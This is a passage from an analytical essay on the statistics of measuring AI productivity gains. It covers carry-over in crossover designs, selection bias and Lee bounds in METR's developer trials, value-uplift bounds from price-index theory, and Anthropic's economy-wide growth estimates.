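A crossover design is a study in which people switch conditions, and carry-over is a lasting effect of the first condition. Medical researchers often leave a gap between treatments so that the first drug can clear the body. *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (2023) explains that the design is best for treatments whose effects disappear when people stop taking them. Knowing how to fix a bug doesn't wear off the way a drug does. According to *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (2024), many software studies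 don't acknowledge the risk of carry-over.

Researchers can avoid having people repeat a task by giving them a different one in each period, as *The Effect of Noise on Software Engineers' Performance* (2018) did. This compares each person with themselves, which helps to estimate the average effect. But nobody does the same task under both conditions, so the share of tasks that AI helps with is still unknown. If two people do each task, one with AI and one without, neither remembers it from an earlier attempt, but the difference between their results can reflect their skills as well as the effect of AI.

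A single pair of times also includes ordinary variation. The same person might take 90 minutes one day and 110 another with the same tools, so a shorter time with AI could be luck. *Lessons learned from IDeAl*, a set of recommendations for small clinical trials, suggests switching each patient between treatments several times to separate the individual's response from this variation. For office work, that would mean repeating the same task many times, and the worker would soon memorize it.

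### The share of tasks a model does reliably

An AI model working alone doesn't have this problem, because it can repeat a task many times with no memory of earlier attempts. Researchers can check several attempts per task and estimate the share of tasks that the model does reliably. This estimate would help an employer decide which work needs less checking, but it is easy to get wrong.

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of success on every task, and an analyst calls a task reliable if at least 9 of 10 drafts pass. About 38% of tasks will qualify by luck alone. On average, 93% of the drafts for those tasks will have passed, although the model's real success rate on them is still 80%. Lijo proposes choosing the reliable tasks using half the drafts and measuring their success rate on the other half. This corrects the inflated success rate, but the analyst will still call some tasks reliable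 even though the model's real success rate on them is below 90%.

Testing more tasks doesn't solve this. If the model writes one draft per task and half the drafts pass, it might have a 50% chance of success on every task, or it might always succeed on half of the tasks and always fail on the rest. The share of tasks with at least 90% reliability could be anywhere from 0 to 56%. A second draft of each task would distinguish these two cases, because in the second case both drafts would always have the same result.

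More drafts per task narrow the range, but only gradually. Ten drafts per task are enough to work out the average reliability across tasks, the average of its square, and so on up to the tenth power. *Exact confidence intervals for the mixing distribution from binomial mixture distribution samples* (2023) explains that any two patterns of reliability that match on all ten averages produce identical results. Lijo calculated the resulting range for a simulated model that was at least 90% reliable on 22.5% of tasks. Even with ten drafts each on an unlimited number of tasks, the data could only show that this share was between 8% and 41%.

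Economists have met the same problem in studies of hiring. *Measuring segregation on small units* (D'Haultfœuille and Rathelot, 2017) studies how much workplaces differ in their chance of hiring someone from a minority group. Each workplace had few employees, so the observed proportions were noisy measures of those chances, and the paper therefore reports bounds.

Analysts can get a single number by assuming that reliability follows a particular type of curve across tasks. When Lijo assumed the right type, the estimate was 22.9%, very close to the truth. When he applied the same method to a model whose tasks had only two levels of reliability, the estimate was 40%, but the true value was 50%. Generating more drafts per task would be safer than guessing the curve, but it takes many. Even if all ten drafts of a task pass, its failure rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Showing that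 the rate is below 10% would take 29 drafts with no failures.

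## What if people or tasks drop out because they need AI?

A randomized trial can only compare tasks that people submit and finish. By late 2025, some programmers disliked working without AI so much that they kept tasks out of METR's second productivity trial, left tasks unfinished or refused to join. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results and their reasons for distrusting them in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

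The trial began in August 2025. Like the early-2025 trial, it randomized whether developers could use AI on each task they submitted from their own open-source projects. METR collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part before. The 47 new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones.

| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
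|---|---|---|
| 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both estimates suggest that AI saved time, but neither interval rules out a slowdown. The returning developers' result is far from the 19% slowdown in early 2025, but the two are not directly comparable. The earlier figure came from all 16 original developers, six of whom did not return, and the tasks were different. METR thinks AI was likely helping developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but regards the trial as very weak evidence of how much more.

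### Why METR calls the result a lower bound

METR found it harder to recruit and keep developers because more of them didn't want to do half their work without AI. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours without it.

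METR (2026) concluded that the trial was missing the developers who expected the most from AI and the tasks on which developers expected it to help most. It therefore called the estimated speed-up a likely lower bound, but thought this selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks.

The early-2025 trial had some of the same selection. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The developer also left out large, open-ended projects because they were hard to describe as a single task, even though AI might have sped them up more.

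Calling the result a lower bound assumes that AI would have helped at least as much, on average, with the missing work as with the work in the trial. The developers' explanations make that plausible, but they are based on expectations, and in early 2025 developers expected AI to save them time when it actually slowed them down. The assumption could still hold, because people could overestimate AI on every task and still know which tasks it helps with most. A bigger problem is that developers also withheld tasks because the work was important or unpleasant, and a task can be unpleasant to do by hand without being much quicker with AI.

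Even if the assumption holds, sampling error means that AI might have slowed the new developers down by as much as 9% on the tasks they submitted. The assumption only implies that the effect on all their work is at least as favourable as the true effect on those tasks.

### Losing work before and after the coin flip

When a developer withholds a task before randomization, the submitted tasks are still randomly assigned, so the trial gives a valid estimate of AI's effect on work that developers were willing to do with or without AI. But this is a different estimand from the effect on all their work, and it becomes less useful as people give more of their work to AI.

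Losing tasks after randomization also biases the comparison. Some of METR's developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of their unaided tasks. If people abandon the hardest tasks when they can't use AI, the remaining unaided tasks are easier than the ones in the AI group.

Suppose half of all tasks take 60 minutes by hand and half take 180, and AI cuts every time by a quarter. The true averages are 120 minutes without AI and 90 with it. If developers abandon 40% of the long tasks when they have to work by hand, the unaided tasks they finish average only 105 minutes. AI then appears to save 14% instead of 25%.

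In this example the loss makes AI look less helpful, which fits METR's description of a lower bound. The bias would make AI look more helpful if developers gave up on unaided tasks that would have been quick, for example because they were boring.

### How much could the withheld work matter?

Let p be the withheld tasks' share of the total time that all the work would take without AI. Then

overall change = (1 − p) × observed change + p × change on the missing work.

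For the new developers, the observed change is −4%. If p is 0.3, the missing work would have to take about 9% longer with AI to cancel the gain, or about 57% less time to bring the overall saving to 20%.

| Missing share of unaided time | Change on missing work that cancels the gain | Change on missing work that gives a 20% saving overall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +36% | Impossible |
| 20% | +16% | −84% |
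| 30% | +9% | −57% |
| 50% | +4% | −36% |

The top right entry is impossible because AI can't cut the time for a task by more than 100%. With an observed saving of 4%, the overall saving can reach 20% only if the missing work accounts for at least a sixth of the unaided time. If p is 0.3, the overall saving is at most about 33%, but it has no lower bound because there is no limit to how much AI might slow the missing work down.

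Nobody measured p. The 30% to 50% in METR's report is the share of developers who withheld some tasks, not the share of tasks withheld. If every developer had the same number of tasks and 40% of developers each withheld a quarter of theirs, only 10% of all tasks would be missing.

Those tasks could still account for much of the time. Suppose the missing 10% take 20 hours each by hand and the rest take 2 hours each. The missing tasks then make up 53% of the unaided time. If AI cuts each of them to 2 hours, as the developer who avoided such issues expected, the overall saving is 49%. A few withheld tasks can therefore change the estimate a lot, but only if developers are right about how much time AI saves on them.

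The formula is exact for total hours, but METR's −4% comes from a regression on log times, so using it here is an approximation. On the log scale, p is the missing share of tasks rather than of time. If p is 30%, the missing tasks would have to take 10% longer with AI to cancel the 4% saving, or 48% less time to bring the overall saving to 20%.

Sampling error adds to this uncertainty. Even if we knew that the missing work was 30% of the total and took 57% less time with AI, the interval for the new developers would still leave the overall saving anywhere from about 11% to 28%.

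### The re-analysis that reached 20%

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (March 2026) used METR's released data to estimate how much AI might have sped up the missing work. TFD found a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The speed-up was 25% for the developer who seemed to benefit most.

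That seven-point difference between tasks somewhat supports METR's assumption, because it suggests that developers could partly predict where AI would help. But TFD gave no margin of error and chose the one-hour cut-off partly because higher cut-offs tended to produce larger differences. The interval for the new developers' overall result is 24 points wide, and a comparison between two subsets of tasks is normally less precise, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

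TFD then supposed that half the tasks and half the developers were missing, and averaged the observed results with guesses about the rest. The calculation amounts to giving equal weight to four kinds of work:

| Work | Speed-up used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' submitted tasks | 6% | Estimated from the trial |
| Participants' withheld tasks | 13% | 6% plus the seven-point difference |
| Absent developers' tasks of the kind people submitted | 25% | The highest estimate for any participant |
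| Absent developers' tasks of the kind people withheld | 32% | 25% plus the seven-point difference |

The average is 19%, and TFD reports 20%, presumably from unrounded figures. Only the top row is an estimate for the work it describes. The other rows apply numbers from the trial to people and tasks outside it. The 25% is also the highest of many noisy estimates, although TFD's model pulls such extremes towards the average.

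The weights are assumptions too. If half the developers are missing and the other half withheld half their tasks, three-quarters of the work is missing, which is hard to reconcile with METR's view that selection affected a minority of developers and tasks. TFD based the figure of one half on two statements by METR, but neither measures how much work was missing. The first gives the share of developers who withheld some tasks. The second describes developers who didn't want to do 50% of their work without AI, and that 50% comes from the coin flip.

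TFD describes the calculation as a rough attempt that deliberately favours large speed-ups, and doesn't present 20% as a best guess. The calculation is a scenario that shows what would follow from one set of assumptions. A bound would have to cover every value the missing work could take. If three-quarters of the unaided time were missing, the overall saving could reach about 77%, and the possible slowdown would have no limit.

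### Trimming the tasks that people finish only with AI

For tasks lost after randomization, a method from the economist David Lee gives bounds without setting a maximum time. Lee developed it to study Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people. Researchers had randomly decided which applicants could enrol, but they could observe wages only for people with jobs, and the programme affected who had a job. *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2009) bounds the effect on wages by removing the surplus of employed people from one group.

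Take an invented trial in which developers finish 95% of the tasks on which they can use AI and 80% of the others. Assume that AI never makes a developer abandon a task that they would have finished by hand. The tasks then fall into three types:

- 80% get finished with or without AI.
- 15% get finished only with AI.
- 5% don't get finished either way.

Randomization gives both groups the same mix, apart from chance. In the group without AI, every finished task is one that people would finish either way. In the AI group, the finished tasks also include those that people finish only with AI, which make up

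(95 − 80) / 95 = 15.8%

of the total. To compare like with like, we would need to remove that 15.8%, but we can't tell which tasks they are. We can, however, work out the two extremes. If they are the slowest tasks in the AI group, removing them gives the lowest possible average time for the rest, and so the largest saving. If they are the quickest, removing them gives the smallest saving. Lee proved that these bounds are sharp.

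Suppose the finished tasks average 70 minutes with AI and 100 without it, as in the 100-minute example before rework, and the times are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 40 minutes. Trimming the slowest tasks from the AI group lowers its average to about 59 minutes, and trimming the fastest raises it to about 81, so AI saves between about 19 and 41 minutes.

The width of the range depends on how much the completion rates differ, because that difference determines how much to trim. Ninety weeks into the Job Corps study, the bounds on the programme's wage effect were 4.2% to 4.3%, even though wages were missing for about 54% of people. The bounds were this narrow because the two groups had nearly the same employment rate. After four years, 61% of the programme group and 57% of the control group had jobs, so Lee trimmed 6.8% of the programme group's wages and got a range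 from about −2% to +10%. Worst-case bounds on the same data ranged from halving wages to more than doubling them.

### What if AI also makes people give up?

The assumption that AI never causes a task to go unfinished is called monotonicity. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) explains that it requires everyone to respond in the same direction. This assumption could easily be false for AI, because an agent might leave code so tangled that the developer abandons a task they would have finished by hand.

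Equal completion rates don't rule this out. If AI lets developers finish 10% of tasks they would otherwise drop but makes them drop a different 10%, both groups finish the same share and there is nothing to trim, but the finished tasks are not comparable. Lee points out that monotonicity can't be tested with data on outcomes, assignments and completion alone. When completion rates are equal, researchers can check whether the finished tasks in the two groups are similar on characteristics recorded beforehand, such as the developers' forecasts. A difference would be evidence against monotonicity, although similar forecasts wouldn't prove it.

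An analyst can calculate bounds without assuming monotonicity if the two groups' completion rates add up to more than 100%, a result that Lee credits to Junni Zhang and Donald Rubin. In the invented trial, developers leave only 5% of tasks unfinished when they can use AI, so they can finish at most 5% of tasks only without it. They must therefore finish at least 75% of tasks either way. The analyst trims 21% of the AI group and 6% of the other group, from opposite ends, and finds that AI saves between about 10 and 50 minutes, so AI still saves time in this example without the assumption.

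A weaker version of monotonicity may be enough. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) describes an approach that allows the direction of the effect on dropout to vary with known characteristics. For example, AI might help people finish large tasks but lead them to abandon small ones.

Such characteristics can also narrow the bounds. If developers forecast beforehand which tasks will be long, the analyst can trim the short and long tasks separately and combine the results. Trimming all tasks together might remove only short ones, which changes the average a lot, while trimming within each group removes some of both and changes it less.

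Lee bounds describe only the tasks that people would finish with or without AI. They leave out the tasks that people finish only with AI, because those have no unaided completion time to compare with. AI may be most valuable for these tasks, so a report should also give the completion rates. In the invented trial, developers finish 15 more tasks in every 100 when they can use AI, and estimates of minutes saved don't include that benefit.

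METR's report doesn't give completion rates for each condition, which the calculation requires. Nor could trimming account for tasks that developers never submitted.

### Trimming in a workplace experiment

*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026), a study that Microsoft researchers ran at the clothing retailer Gap, shows that trimming can undermine one finding but not another. Everyone had Microsoft's Copilot, and the study compared ways of using it. In the first task, 97 pairs of employees wrote a plan however they liked. Another 97 pairs had to meet online, discuss the plan and ask Copilot to draft it from a transcript of the conversation.

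Ninety-three of the pairs who worked freely produced a document, as did 71 of those who had to follow the protocol. An AI grader gave the free pairs' documents an average score of 15.6 out of 22 and the protocol pairs' documents 10.7. After trimming 23.7% of the free pairs' documents, the researchers estimated that the protocol reduced scores by 3.3 to 7.0 points. Allowing for sampling error widened the range to 1.6 to 8.7 points, so missing documents alone were unlikely to explain the lower scores.

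In the second task, people worked alone after one of two kinds of training. People with standard training produced 123 documents, of which 76 (62%) got a perfect score. People trained to treat AI as a "thought partner" produced 87, of which 67 (77%) were perfect. Each group started with 194 people, so the calculation removes 36 documents from the standard group. That group's rate falls to 46% (40 of 87) if all 36 were perfect and rises to 87% (76 of 87) if none were. The effect of the new training is therefore between −10 and +31 percentage points, so the apparent 15-point gain could be a loss.

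Monotonicity is questionable in the first task. It requires that any pair that would produce a document under the protocol would also produce one when working freely, but some pairs may need the protocol's structure. The bounds also don't address other problems with the comparison. All the free pairs worked in the morning and all the others in the afternoon, and the grader tended to give longer documents higher scores.

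### Asking why the work went unfinished

Some tasks go unfinished for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a holiday or the end of the study. In *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness*, Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues (2024) propose varying the share of missing outcomes that could bias the result, much as Kline and Santos did for missing earnings.

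Suppose again that 95% of tasks are finished with AI and 80% without it, and that 70% of the finished tasks pass review at the first attempt with AI, compared with 60% without it. If none of the losses are related to whether the work would have passed, AI raises the pass rate by 10 percentage points. If all of them might be, the effect is between −1.5 and +23.5 points. The conclusion that AI raises the pass rate holds until about 87% of the losses in each group might be related in this way, which is its breakdown point.

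Researchers can learn something about that share by asking people why they stopped. A breakdown point of 87% would be reassuring if most developers had run out of time at the end of the study, but less so if they said they couldn't face the work without AI.

### Timing several agents at once

In late 2025, developers increasingly used AI agents, which can work on a task for some time without supervision. Developers often did something else while an agent worked, and some told METR that this made it hard to say how long each task had taken.

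Suppose two tasks would each take an hour by hand. A developer sets an agent to work on each, switches between them and finishes both in 70 minutes. If she records 70 minutes for each task, AI appears to slow her down by 17%, even though the total time fell from 120 minutes to 70, a saving of 42%.

Timing errors can also make AI look too helpful. A developer doing one task by hand might keep stopping to direct an agent on another. If he records the interruptions as part of the manual task, work without AI looks slower than it is. METR judged the timing problem less severe than the selection problem, but it weakens the case for calling the result a lower bound because the error could go in either direction. Some developers also told METR that the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions, so even accurate times might not be for comparable work.

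### How METR changed its design

METR considered several ways to address these problems. More people might follow the rules in shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay. Assigning each developer to use AI on all tasks or none would reduce the incentive to withhold particular tasks, but more people might refuse to take part, and the estimates would be less precise. Giving everyone the same task would prevent developers from choosing which work to submit.

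METR piloted a version of the last idea in November 2026 and described it in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

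Nobody had to work without AI, so the pilot removed the main reason developers had given for staying away. Counting only active human time also excludes the waiting that made the earlier times hard to interpret, although it requires a clear rule for what counts as active. But the pilot covers a single task and only compares one model with another. The uplift over no AI also depends on how much Opus 4.6 helps, which the pilot did not measure. Fable 5 would make people 1.8 times as fast at this task as they would be by hand if Opus 4.6 doesn't help at all, and roughly 3.6 times as fast if Opus 4.6 doubles their speed.

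## What does faster work on chosen tasks say about its value?

METR's fixed research task did not let people choose their own work, but people in ordinary jobs do choose, and AI changes what they choose. Some developers in the late-2025 trial told METR that with AI agents they took on different kinds of tasks that suited the agents' strengths. The hours saved on such tasks can be a poor measure of how much more valuable the developers' work became.

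In May 2026, METR compared value uplift, which allows for changes in the mix of tasks, with two measures based on time alone. *Old-task uplift* is how many times faster people could do their pre-AI mix of work if they had AI. *New-task uplift* is how many times longer their current mix of work would take without AI. Under some simplifying assumptions,

old-task uplift ≤ value uplift ≤ new-task uplift.

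Old-task uplift leaves out the benefit of moving to work that AI speeds up. New-task uplift overstates the benefit because its baseline has people doing tasks by hand that they would never have chosen to do that way.

### A software engineer's day

METR's example is an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing documents and pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). Without AI, each document or pull request takes an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request and makes no difference to documents. The engineer spends four hours on each kind of work both before and after getting AI, so daily output rises from four pull requests to eight and stays at four documents.

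With AI, the old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, an old-task uplift of 33%. Without AI, the new day's work would take 12 hours instead of eight, a new-task uplift of 50%. The value uplift depends on how much different mixes of documents and pull requests are worth. METR supposes that value is the square root of the product of the two counts, so many pull requests with hardly any documents are worth little. The day's value then rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%.

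In METR's second example, a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI.

| Measure | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Old-task uplift | 33% | 67% |
| Value uplift | 41% | 124% |
| New-task uplift | 50% | 200% |

Time records and speed-ups are enough to calculate the top and bottom rows. The middle row also requires the square-root rule, which nobody could observe in a real job. That rule matters more as the speed-up gets larger. Here, the gap between the top and bottom rows grows from 17 percentage points to 133.

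### Why value lies between the two

Let mᵢ be the speed-up on task i, so that m is 2 if AI halves the time. Let tᵢ be the share of working time that went to the task before AI, and t′ᵢ the share that goes to it now. Then

1 / Σ(tᵢ / mᵢ) ≤ value uplift ≤ Σ(t′ᵢ × mᵢ).

The left side is old-task uplift and the right side is new-task uplift. In the first example, old-task uplift is 1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/2) = 1.33 and new-task uplift is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5.

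The proof compares what the engineer chose with what they could have chosen, an approach economists call revealed preference. With AI, the engineer could keep the old mix and produce 33% more of everything in eight hours. If that is worth 33% more, the engineer would only choose a different mix worth at least as much, so the gain is at least 33%. Before AI, the engineer had time for two-thirds of the new day's work but chose the old mix. The old mix must therefore have been worth at least two-thirds as much as the new one, so the gain is at most 50%.

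The result comes from the theory of price indices, and METR traces it to the economist A. A. Konüs in 1924. Konüs studied how much a change in prices alters the cost of living. The answer lies between an index based on what people used to buy and one based on what they buy now. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) applies this to work by treating the time a task takes as its price.

### When only one set of time shares is known

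A company may not have recorded how staff spent their time before AI, or may have records only from that time. Bounds are still possible, but they are wider.

| Time shares known | Value uplift, twice as fast | Value uplift, five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new | 33% to 50% | 67% to 200% |
| Old only | 33% to 100% | 67% to 400% |
| New only | 0% to 50% | 0% to 200% |
| Neither | 0% to 100% | 0% to 400% |

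If the new shares are unknown, the upper bound is the largest speed-up on any task, because the engineer might now do only that task. If the old shares are unknown, the lower bound is the smallest speed-up, which is zero here because AI doesn't help with documents.

The gain in value can be zero in the "new only" row. Suppose documents and pull requests are interchangeable and equally valuable. By hand, a document takes one hour and a pull request takes five, so the engineer writes eight documents a day and no pull requests. With AI, both take an hour, so the engineer can do four of each without losing value. That work would take 24 hours by hand, so new-task uplift is 200%, but the engineer still produces eight equally valuable items.

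All these figures treat the speed-ups as known. If nobody timed rework and the true speed-up on pull requests could be anything from 1.5 to 2, the lower bound has to use 1.5 and the upper bound 2. The range in the first example then widens from 33–50% to 20–50%.

### How easily one task replaces another

The elasticity of substitution between tasks measures how strongly people shift towards a task when it becomes quicker relative to others. It ranges from zero, where people need the tasks in fixed proportions, to infinity, where the tasks are interchangeable. METR's square-root rule has an elasticity of 1, so the share of time spent on each task stays the same whatever the speed-up.

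If the elasticity, σ, is the same at every speed, and AI makes one task m times as fast, then

value uplift = [(1 − t) + t × m^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1)),

where t is that task's old share of time. At σ = 1 the formula becomes m^t. The table applies it to the engineer whose pull requests become five times as fast and previously took half the day.

| Elasticity | Share of time on pull requests with AI | Value uplift | New-task uplift |
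|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 91% | 124% |
| 1 | 50% | 124% | 200% |
| 2 | 83% | 200% | 333% |
| Infinite | 100% | 400% | 400% |

Old-task uplift is 67% in every row. An analyst who knows the time shares before and after AI can therefore work out the elasticity and report a single number, such as 124% if the shares didn't change. Unlike the bounds, this assumes that the elasticity stayed constant as the speed-up rose from one to five, and that nothing else changed how the engineer spent the day.

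### When the ordering breaks down

The proof assumed constant returns, meaning that 33% more of everything is worth 33% more. Extra output is often worth less, for example because colleagues don't have time to review it. If doubling all output raised its value by only 41%, value uplift in the first example could be as low as 15%, well below the old-task figure of 33%.

Cunningham and Whitfill also define value uplift in units of time, as how many times longer it would take to reach a given level of value without AI. This uplift is at least the old-task uplift when measured at the level of value people reached before AI, and at most the new-task uplift when measured at the level they reach now. With constant returns the two measurements are equal, so both bounds apply to one number. Without constant returns they may differ, and an analyst who reports a single range is mixing bounds on two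 different quantities.

The ordering also requires people to know how much AI helps them. Suppose the elasticity is 2 and the engineer, whose tasks each take an hour by hand, believes that AI triples the speed of writing pull requests. Given that belief, it is sensible to spend six hours a day on them instead of four. But suppose AI makes each one take 19% longer, as it did with the issues in METR's early-2025 trial. Old-task uplift is then −9%, new-task uplift is −12% and the value of the day's work falls by 16%. The two bounds are in the wrong order, and the true value is below both.

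METR mentions other reasons for doubt. People may use AI on a task to learn how it works, expecting to benefit later, and employers struggle to reward staff for the value of their work. There is also no standard way to divide a day into tasks, and a different division can change the bounds.

### Tasks people do only because AI made them cheap

METR calls tasks that people do only because AI has made them easy "Cadillac tasks". *Formal Uplift* reports that one of its two authors began building personal apps with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once a model could produce a working app from a single request. Earlier AI tools had reduced the effort, but not enough to make building the apps worthwhile.

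His decision not to build the apps earlier limits how much they can be worth. Suppose an app would take 200 hours by hand, 20 hours with the earlier tools and 2 hours now. He passed it up when it would have taken 20 hours and built it when it took 2, so it was worth at least 2 but less than 20 hours of his time. His gain is between 0 and 18 hours per app, although comparing the time with and without AI would suggest a saving of 198 hours. Records of what people declined to do with weaker tools can narrow the bounds in the same way.

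Cunningham and Whitfill suspect that such tasks are common and partly explain why workers report feeling 2 to 10 times as productive while economic growth remains modest. This is also why METR asked about value and speed separately in its 2026 survey.

### Substitution within a category

Economists rarely have data on individual tasks. They usually work with categories, such as those in O*NET, a US database that lists the tasks in each occupation. People can change what they do within a category without changing the total time they spend on that category.

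Suppose an office worker spends four hours of a 40-hour week on memos. Before AI, all the memos are about confidential matters, and AI doesn't speed up memos of that kind. With AI, the worker spends two hours on confidential memos and two on background summaries, which would take five times as long by hand. An analyst sees 10% of working time going to memos both before and after, and a fivefold speed-up in the chatbot transcripts. The formula for an elasticity of 1 gives 5^0.1 = 1.17, a gain of 17%.

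The bounds for the actual tasks run from 0% to 20%. AI speeds up none of the old work, so old-task uplift is zero. The new week's work would take 48 hours by hand, so new-task uplift is 20%. If the summaries are worth only slightly more than the memos they replaced, the gain in value is close to zero. If AI sped up summaries fiftyfold and the hours stayed the same, the analyst's estimate would rise to 48%, but the lower bound would still be zero. More generally, METR notes that any speed-up on the observed tasks, however large, is compatible with an arbitrarily small gain in value if people substitute enough within categories.

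### Anthropic's estimate for the whole economy

Anthropic relied on such categories to extrapolate from 100,000 conversations to 1.8% a year of extra US labour productivity growth. It matched conversations to O*NET tasks, had Claude estimate how much of each occupation's time goes to each task, and weighted the results by wages. It assumed that the whole economy would adopt AI over ten years and that models would not improve, and it counted tasks that didn't appear in the conversations as having no gain.

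In METR's summary of the calculation, people regularly use Claude for about 11% of tasks, weighted by wages, and it cuts the time those tasks take by 80%, making them five times as fast. The gain is then 0.11 × ln 5, or around 17%, which is 1.8% a year over ten years. The formula is Hulten's theorem, which is accurate for small changes and amounts to assuming an elasticity of 1 for large ones.

Even if both numbers are right, the gain could be far from 17%. The old-task uplift is 1 / (0.89 + 0.11/5), a gain of about 10%, or 0.9% a year. If those tasks still take 11% of working time after AI, the new-task uplift is 44%, or 3.7% a year.

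In January 2026, Anthropic repeated the exercise with a million conversations from Claude.ai, its chat service, and a million records from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. It then changed one assumption at a time.

| Calculation | Claude.ai (points a year) | API (points a year) | Unobserved quantity addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 1.8 | 1.8 | – |
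| Adjusted for task success | 1.2 | 1.0 | Whether Claude's work was usable |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | How far slow tasks hold back a job |
| Both changes | 0.8 | 0.6 | Both |
| Elasticity of 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 | How far workers can specialise |

To adjust for success, Anthropic multiplied the logarithm of each task's speed-up by Claude's estimated success rate. College-level work on Claude.ai succeeded 66% of the time, which reduces a fivefold speed-up to about 2.9. This method is reasonable if, as Anthropic argues, workers use Claude only for the parts of a task it does well. But if every failure meant redoing the whole task by hand, the average time would be 54% of the unaided time: 20% for working with Claude and 34% for redoing failed tasks. The speed-up would then be only 1.9, and the annual gain about 0.7 points instead of 1.2.

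The elasticity of 0.5 represents bottlenecks. Teachers, for example, can plan lessons faster with AI but still spend as long in the classroom. Anthropic's formula keeps each task's share of working time fixed, and its result happens to equal the old-task uplift within each occupation when the elasticity is 0.5. Workers who can move time to the bottleneck will do at least that well, so if the speed-ups and old time shares are right, the figures of 0.9 and 0.7 are lower bounds whatever the elasticity.

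The cut-off for which tasks to count had a larger effect than any of these choices. Anthropic counted only tasks with at least 200 conversations in the million. Including every task with at least 15 would have raised the estimate to roughly 5 points a year. Anthropic chose the cut-off because it reproduced the earlier 1.8 for Claude.ai, so the agreement between the two Claude.ai estimates is not independent evidence for that figure.

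None of the revisions dealt with substitution within categories. METR would normally expect the method to underestimate the gain, because Anthropic's weights come from the pre-AI mix of tasks. But it thinks the 17% is probably an overestimate, since the fivefold speed-up is unlikely to apply to all the old work in each category. Nobody has measured q, the share of that old work to which the speed-up does apply. With an elasticity of 1, the annual gain is about 1.8 × q percentage points, so the conclusion that AI adds at least one point a year fails if q is below 56%, or below 83% after the success adjustment for Claude.ai.

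*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, begins to separate the work within a category by treating each performance of a task, such as one contract review, as done either with AI or without it. For mid-2026, it assumes that AI is relevant to 14% of the economy's work and that people use it for a tenth of that. It also uses much smaller speed-ups, of 1.35 to 1.57 times, drawing on field trials and leading firms. Replacing the fivefold speed-up in the original calculation with these would reduce the 17% gain to between 3% and 5%, even with universal adoption.

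Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios put US GDP in 2030 at 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% above its level without AI, partly because AI leads to more investment. AI performs 4%, 12% or 30% of all work in that year, and the speed-up also differs between scenarios. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. All three use an elasticity of 0.5, although published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. The spread in GDP therefore doesn't include the uncertainty about how easily one task replaces another.

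## What can surveys and logs show when nobody works without AI?

Formulas for value uplift require an estimate of how long work would take without AI, but by 2026 many developers did too little unaided work for researchers to time it. Researchers instead ask people to guess the unaided time, have a model guess it from records of the work, or infer the uplift from how much people now produce.

### Asking people how much AI helps

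Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. METR also asked three questions about value: how long respondents would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would need to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. Across these questions, the median estimates of value with AI ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value without it.

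METR expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figures. In one of its examples, an academic spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The week's work would have taken 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times as long without AI, but the website may be worth very little, so an accurate answer about speed would tend to exceed the gain in value. But METR had designed two of the value questions to give matching answers, and the answers differed, so some of the spread comes from the wording.

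Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. Worst-case bounds are useless at that response rate, because the missing 98% of answers could put the median for everyone emailed anywhere. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. The survey medians are probably too high, but they summarize guesses and don't bound the true uplift from above or below.

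### Correcting a self-report

METR knows of only one study that collected both self-reports and experimental results from the same people on the same measure, its own early-2025 trial. Developers in that trial believed their tasks took about 80% as long with AI as without it, but the tasks actually took 119% as long. The error was about 40 percentage points, or a factor of about 1.5.

An analyst could apply either version of that error to the 2026 survey. A reported threefold speed-up implies that the work takes 33% of the unaided time. The speed-up falls to 1.4 if the true figure is 40 percentage points higher, at 73%, and to 2 if it is 1.5 times as high, at 50%.

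| Reported uplift | True uplift if overstated by a factor of 1.5 | True uplift if overstated by 40 points | Error that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (lowest value median) | 0.9 | 0.9 | Factor of 1.4, or 29 points |
| 2 (highest value median) | 1.3 | 1.1 | Factor of 2, or 50 points |
| 3 (speed median) | 2.0 | 1.4 | Factor of 3, or 67 points |

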